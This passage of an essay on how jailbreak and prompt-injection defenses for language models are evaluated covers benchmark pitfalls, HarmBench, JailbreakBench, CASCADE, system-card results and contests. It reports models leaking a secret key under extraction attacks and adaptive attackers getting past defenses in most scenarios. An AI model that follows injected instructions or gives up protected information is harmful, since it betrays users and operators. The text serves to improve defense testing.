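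The first version of the paper took 16,500 attack attempts, including those on Model E. The second takes 30,000 for tuning and up to 90,000 for the main test, about seven times as many in total, and also requires designing an adaptive attack. The rerun that removed the lead took only 2,400 attempts, so a team that can run only one extra experiment should probably choose that one.

### What 72 papers left out

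*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest check of current practice. It covers 72 peer-reviewed papers from 2023 and 2024 that combine language models with security, published at eight leading security and software engineering conferences. Two reviewers from a team of 15 independently checked each paper for nine pitfalls, then resolved their disagreements. Their initial agreement was moderate, averaging 0.55 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

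| Pitfall | Papers affected, at least partly or probably | Of these, papers that discuss it |
|---|---|---|
| Model ambiguity: no exact model version | 62 | 0 |
| Data leakage: test data may be in the training data | 47 | 10 |
| Surrogate fallacy: claims about models that nobody tested | 34 | 5 |
| Context truncation: inputs too long for the model | 24 | 10 |
| Prompt sensitivity: one fixed or inadequate prompt | 23 | 5 |
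| Spurious correlations: the model learns an irrelevant clue | 22 | 2 |
| Data poisoning: unchecked training data from the internet | 20 | 0 |
| Label inaccuracy: nobody checked a model's labels | 15 | 9 |
| Model collapse: training on text written by models | at least 10 | 0 |

All 72 papers had at least one pitfall that was fully or partly present. Model ambiguity accounts for much of this, since it alone affected 62 papers. The papers discussed only 15.7% of all the cases found, including probable ones.

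A comparison should report the exact version of each model it tests, because versions that share a name can give different results. Evertz and colleagues told models to keep a key secret and made 1,000 attempts to extract it, using 16 kinds of attack. One version of GPT-3.5 Turbo revealed the key in 4.6% of attempts and another in 16.1%. Compressed copies of open models, which store each parameter with fewer bits, varied even more. Two distributors' 8-bit copies of the same CodeLlama model had attack success rates of 14% and 63%.

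Their other experiments cover three more pitfalls. Adding 20% of the test set to the training data raised a bug detector's F1 score, an accuracy measure that runs from 0 to 1, by 0.08 to 0.11. About half of the vulnerable functions in three standard datasets were too long for a model that reads 512 tokens (word fragments) at a time. Eight of the 15 vulnerability-detection papers used at least one model with a limit of 512 tokens or fewer. Over ten generations of models, each trained on code from the one before, the output became steadily stranger and more erratic.

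One experiment suggests that the leakage count may be too high. The reviewers rated 27 of the 47 leakage cases as only likely, for example because the test data was public before the model's training ended. But when they gave seven models half of a commit message or function from one such public dataset, none could complete any of the 200 samples. This doesn't rule out leakage, because a model can learn from data without being able to recite it.

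*Chasing Shadows* found at least one of its nine pitfalls in every paper it reviewed, but this doesn't mean that every defense paper has an inflated result. About half of the papers used language models for jobs such as finding software bugs, and only some of the pitfalls concern tuning freedom. Authors can get a better result by choosing a convenient model version, prompt or judge, and leaked test data no longer works as a held-out test. Poisoned data, truncated inputs and model collapse are different problems. The nine pitfalls also don't include untuned rivals, unreported settings, single training runs or weak attacks.

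### What shared benchmarks fix

A shared benchmark takes some decisions away from researchers. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) found at least nine different test setups in earlier papers on automated attacks. The length of the model's reply varied between papers, and changing only that could shift the ASR by up to 30% when researchers judged success by searching for set phrases. HarmBench fixes the length at 512 tokens. It has 100 harmful goals for tuning and 410 for testing, and it forbids tuning on the test goals.

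JailbreakBench stores each attack's prompts, settings and query count. It pairs 100 harmful goals with 100 harmless requests on the same topics, and submitted attacks and defenses may not use its judge. Compliance depends partly on submitters' honesty because anyone can download the test goals and the judge, though Chao and colleagues reserve the right to check submissions by hand.

Authors can still choose between JailbreakBench and HarmBench, which are not interchangeable. JailbreakBench cuts replies off at 150 tokens by default. Its judge agreed with human experts on 90.7% of 300 examples, compared with 78.3% for HarmBench's judge, although JailbreakBench's creators chose the examples. Both benchmarks test only the model's single most likely reply, so they miss successes that an attacker could get by sending the same prompt many times.

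Neither benchmark can supply attacks designed for defenses released after it. JailbreakBench lets researchers submit such attacks, but its own first results for defenses reuse prompts that worked on undefended models. In that test, the defense SmoothLLM cut the strongest attack's success rate on Llama-2 from 90% to 0%. Chao and colleagues describe this as possibly the simplest kind of evaluation and say that better attacks might raise the figure, so quoting only the 0% will mislead readers. JailbreakBench is also lenient about utility, flagging a defense only if it refuses more than 90% of the benchmark's harmless requests.

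CASCADE, the study by Luo and Han, controls more of these choices by having one team run all 19 attacks and 15 defenses. Besides setting equal query budgets and screening defenses for utility, the team gives every attacker the same access to the model, keeps each attack's budget unchanged when it faces a defense, and weighs safety, utility and compute use in the final choice.

Luo and Han also labeled 500 outputs by hand to choose a judge. They included outputs from defended models, which many comparisons of judges leave out. The HarmBench judge agreed with their labels on 90% of the defended outputs, a better result than in JailbreakBench's comparison.

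Luo and Han then tested their three recommended combinations of defenses on two newer models with 200 goals, only 13.5% of which overlapped with their earlier goals. The combinations cut the ASR by 85% to 100%. The safest one also refused about 8% of harmless but sensitive requests, while the undefended models refused none. This is good evidence that the combinations still work on new models and new goals. But the test used the same five attacks that had guided the selection, so it doesn't show whether the combinations work against new attacks. It also included no rejected combinations, so it can't show that the selection procedure picked the best ones.

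Luo and Han selected the five attacks using undefended models. They explain that choosing attacks to beat particular defenses could look like cherry-picking, and that testing every attack on every defense would take too many resources. Those reasons are sensible in a study of 15 defenses, but a defense that does well in CASCADE should still be tested against an attack built specifically to beat it.

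Xu and colleagues propose a broader framework with 14 metrics for attacks, defenses and judges, including how stable an attack's success is across runs. They report that these metrics often contradict conclusions drawn from ASR alone. With 14 metrics, authors also have more results to choose from, so the framework would work best if they named a main metric in advance.

### What AI companies report

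AI companies publish a system card with each major model that describes its abilities and safety tests. Some cards report prompt injection results in more detail than many research papers do. In February 2026, according to the news site VentureBeat, the card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 gave separate results by environment, number of attempts and whether safeguards were used. In a coding environment, no attack succeeded within 200 attempts. When the model operated a computer through its screen without safeguards, 17.8% of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and 78.6% within 200. Safeguards lowered the 200-attempt figure to 57.1%.

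Those last two percentages match 11 and 8 out of 14 scenarios. If there were only 14, the 95% interval around 78.6% would run from about 52% to 92%, and the apparent benefit of the safeguards would be a difference of only three scenarios.

Anthropic's September 2026 *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 shows how much a result can depend on the attacker. The security company Gray Swan ran an automated attacker called Shade in 40 coding scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. It then repeated the test with a new version of Shade, trained for longer and on more varied attacks. The table gives results for models with extended thinking and no special protection against prompt injection.

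| Model | Older attacker, attempts | Older attacker, scenarios | Newer attacker, attempts | Newer attacker, scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.3% | 31 of 40 | 56.9% | 38 of 40 |
| Fable 5 | 9.7% | 31 of 40 | 86.9% | 40 of 40 |
| Opus 5 | 2.7% | 27 of 40 | 90.9% | 40 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 19.5% | 36 of 40 |

Opus 5 looks much safer than Fable 5.1 against the older attacker but much less safe against the newer one. The metric also affects how safe a model looks. A program that checks incoming material for hidden instructions cut the newer attacker's success rate on Fable 5.1 to 12.8% of attempts, but at least one attempt still succeeded in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

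The Fable 5.1 row mostly describes a different model. A filter for cyber misuse passed many requests to the older Opus 4.8, which gave 95% of the valid responses in the first test. In both tests, every successful attack recorded for Fable 5.1 was against Opus 4.8. Fable 5.1 itself withstood all 369 requests it answered in the first test and all 2,826 in the second. But the filter had probably diverted the requests most like a cyberattack, so these results don't show how Fable 5.1 would have handled the requests sent to Opus 4.8.

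Readers know all this because Anthropic reported it. The card also says that the attackers trained on the same 40 scenarios used for the test, and it corrects an earlier error in which runs labeled "without thinking" had thinking turned on. It names the newer attacker as the main coding test from now on, so readers would notice if the company returned to the easier one. But the two coding tables have no intervals, and people without access to Shade can't repeat the test.

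Summaries can still make a defense look stronger than the full results do. In the summary of an earlier card, Anthropic highlighted that Mythos 5 had the best score yet on Gray Swan's prompt injection benchmark, which uses a fixed set of attacks. The newer Shade attacker succeeded in all 40 scenarios against Fable 5, the public version of the same model.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has separate sections for static jailbreaks, jailbreaks spread over several messages, and prompt injection, so readers can at least tell which jailbreak test is static. Google DeepMind described adaptive attacks on its Gemini models in a separate paper in 2025. Each company chooses its own attackers, which makes the companies' figures hard to compare. Gray Swan's benchmark runs the same attacks on several companies' models, but the recent Claude models had Anthropic's general filters on, and Anthropic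 says the other models may or may not have had additional safeguards.

### Why isn't the standard routine?

The people who test a new defense usually built it. Their knowledge of the defense should help them attack it, but a successful attack may keep them from publishing the paper. HarmBench raises a similar concern because it introduced its own training defense in the same paper as the benchmark.

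Strong attacks can also require a lot of computing. In JailbreakBench's tests, the attack GCG used about 256,000 queries per goal, and CASCADE took about 2,200 hours of processor time on high-end chips. Skill may be scarcer than computing power, though. On Llama-2, GCG achieved 3% of the goals, while a random search with a hand-tuned template achieved 90% with an average of 25 queries. That average excludes the queries used to prepare the template and a starting point for the search.

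Conferences and journals add to the problem by preferring new methods with large gains. In 2018, D. Sculley and colleagues argued in *Winner's Curse?* that machine learning rewarded researchers more for beating earlier methods than for careful experiments. They asked authors to tune every baseline properly and publish the tuning results. The same year, Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt wrote in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* that papers credited new designs for gains that came from better settings. They partly blamed the field's rapid growth, which had left too few experienced reviewers. A busy reviewer can check whether a defense has the lowest number in the table much more easily than how hard the authors tuned the rival defense.

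### Preregistration, registered reports and contests

Preregistration means filing the main metric, the selection rule and the planned analysis before running the test. In a registered report, a journal also reviews the plan and agrees to publish the paper whatever the result, so researchers have much less reason to search for a favorable result. Anne Scheel and colleagues found in 2021 that 96% of ordinary psychology papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44% of registered reports. Researchers may save their riskier ideas for registered reports, so the format may not explain the whole gap.

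Delay is a serious objection in AI, because the tested model could be replaced during a review that lasts several months. Filing a plan without waiting for a journal takes only a day or two, but it doesn't guarantee publication.

Adaptive attacks are harder to plan, because the attacker has to react to what the defense does. The defense team can therefore commit to its settings, metric and utility limit while leaving the attacker free to try anything within the threat model. The attacker needs to commit only to a minimum effort and to reporting every attack tried.

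Plans can also become a formality. A plan like "We will evaluate robustness with standard attacks" rules out almost nothing. Reviewers could ask whether two teams following it would choose the same setting and report the same main number. Evertz and colleagues likewise say they don't intend their guidelines as a fixed checklist.

In a contest, people other than a defense's designers attack it. In a 2024 competition at SaTML, a conference on secure machine learning, teams first submitted defenses meant to stop a model from revealing a secret, and other teams attacked them. Attackers got past every defense at least once. Companies can run a permanent contest by paying for successful attacks, and one of Anthropic's system cards lists a live bug bounty among its tests with adaptive attackers.

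Contests have their own selection effects. Participants go where the prizes and easy targets are, so a defense may survive because few people attacked it. Organizers can reduce this problem by reporting how many people attacked each defense and for how long. Attacks collected in a contest also make a biased benchmark. Anthropic notes that models targeted in Gray Swan's competitions usually do worse on the resulting benchmark, because participants tailored their attacks to those models, so it leaves them out of the comparison in its card.

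Small research groups may be unable to pay for three seeds, five models and a prize fund. If conferences required the whole standard, research on defenses could be left to large companies, which also have the most to gain from favorable results. Conferences could instead require the inexpensive items from everyone and set the other requirements according to what each paper claims. A group that can afford only one model and one training run can still state its metric in advance, report all ten settings it tried, retest the best one on new prompts and limit its claim to that model.
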